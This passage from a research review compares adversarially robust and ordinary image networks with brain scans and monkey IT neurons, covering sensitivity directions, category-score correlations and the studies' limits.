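McNeal and Ratan Murty also checked whether the models shared any sensitive directions beyond the single most effective change. For each model, they took the 50 brain locations it predicted best and calculated the 50 directions in image space that moved those predictions most. The sets for different ordinary models hardly overlapped. Two random sets of 50 directions in a 150,528-dimensional space would hardly overlap either, so the models looked almost unrelated on this measure.

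The directions for adversarially trained models overlapped more with one another than those for ordinary models did, and a change of the same size shifted these models' predictions much less. McNeal and Ratan Murty then enlarged the changes until every model's prediction had shifted by the same amount. For adversarially trained models, changes meant to raise the response of an area that responds most to places turned people into parts of the background, while changes meant to lower it blurred or erased the scenery. For ordinary models, the changes needed were still too small to see.

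McNeal and Ratan Murty take the stability of robust models as a sign that these models are closer to the brain, partly because they assume that the brain ignores changes people can't see. The IT recordings cast doubt on that assumption, since changes of a similar size reversed the preferences of single sites. Brain scans pool the activity of many neurons, which could hide such effects. The disagreement between the ordinary models is stronger evidence against them, because it doesn't depend on how sensitive the brain is.

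### Whether robust networks represent categories as monkeys do

Qian and colleagues compared networks with monkeys without making small changes to images. For each pair of categories, such as cars and boats, they found the combination of neurons or network units that best separated the two, and used it to score how car-like or boat-like each image was. They measured how well the scores from two observers (monkeys or networks) correlated across images of the same category. The correlation is positive if the cars that score as more boat-like for one observer also tend to score that way for the other. Two observers can be equally accurate and still have a correlation of zero, because different images can be difficult for each.

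The table gives the average correlations, corrected for noise.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 ordinary ImageNet networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 adversarially trained networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger datasets with the monkeys | 0.24 |
| Adversarially trained networks with one another | 0.69 |

Robust networks agreed closely with one another but matched the monkeys no better than ordinary networks did. Among the 43 ordinary networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to match the monkeys less well, with a correlation of −0.70.

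These results weaken one argument for using robust networks as models of the brain. Image changes designed on one robust network carry over fairly well to others, which could mean that they have all learned the features the brain uses. But the networks agree closely with one another and poorly with monkeys, as one would expect if adversarial training led them to a shared solution that differs from the brain's.

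The study has several limits. It used only two monkeys, and their neurons may not represent cars and tables as the important categories they are for people. Qian and colleagues compared the neurons only with the last layer before each network's category scores, but in Guo and colleagues' work, a somewhat earlier layer best matched IT. The robust networks came from RobustBench, where the usual ImageNet budget is in L-infinity, but the successful experiments on neurons and people relied mainly on networks trained with L2 budgets.

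The two studies can both be right because McNeal and Ratan Murty examined how a model's predictions change close to a photograph, while Qian and colleagues examined how responses differ between photographs that are far apart. A model could correctly predict which small changes excite a neuron but not which cars look most like boats. McNeal and Ratan Murty acknowledge that other kinds of model may capture this larger-scale structure better. For small changes, the most direct evidence still favours robust networks, since the robust network that Prince and colleagues tested on neurons did much better than its ordinary counterpart.
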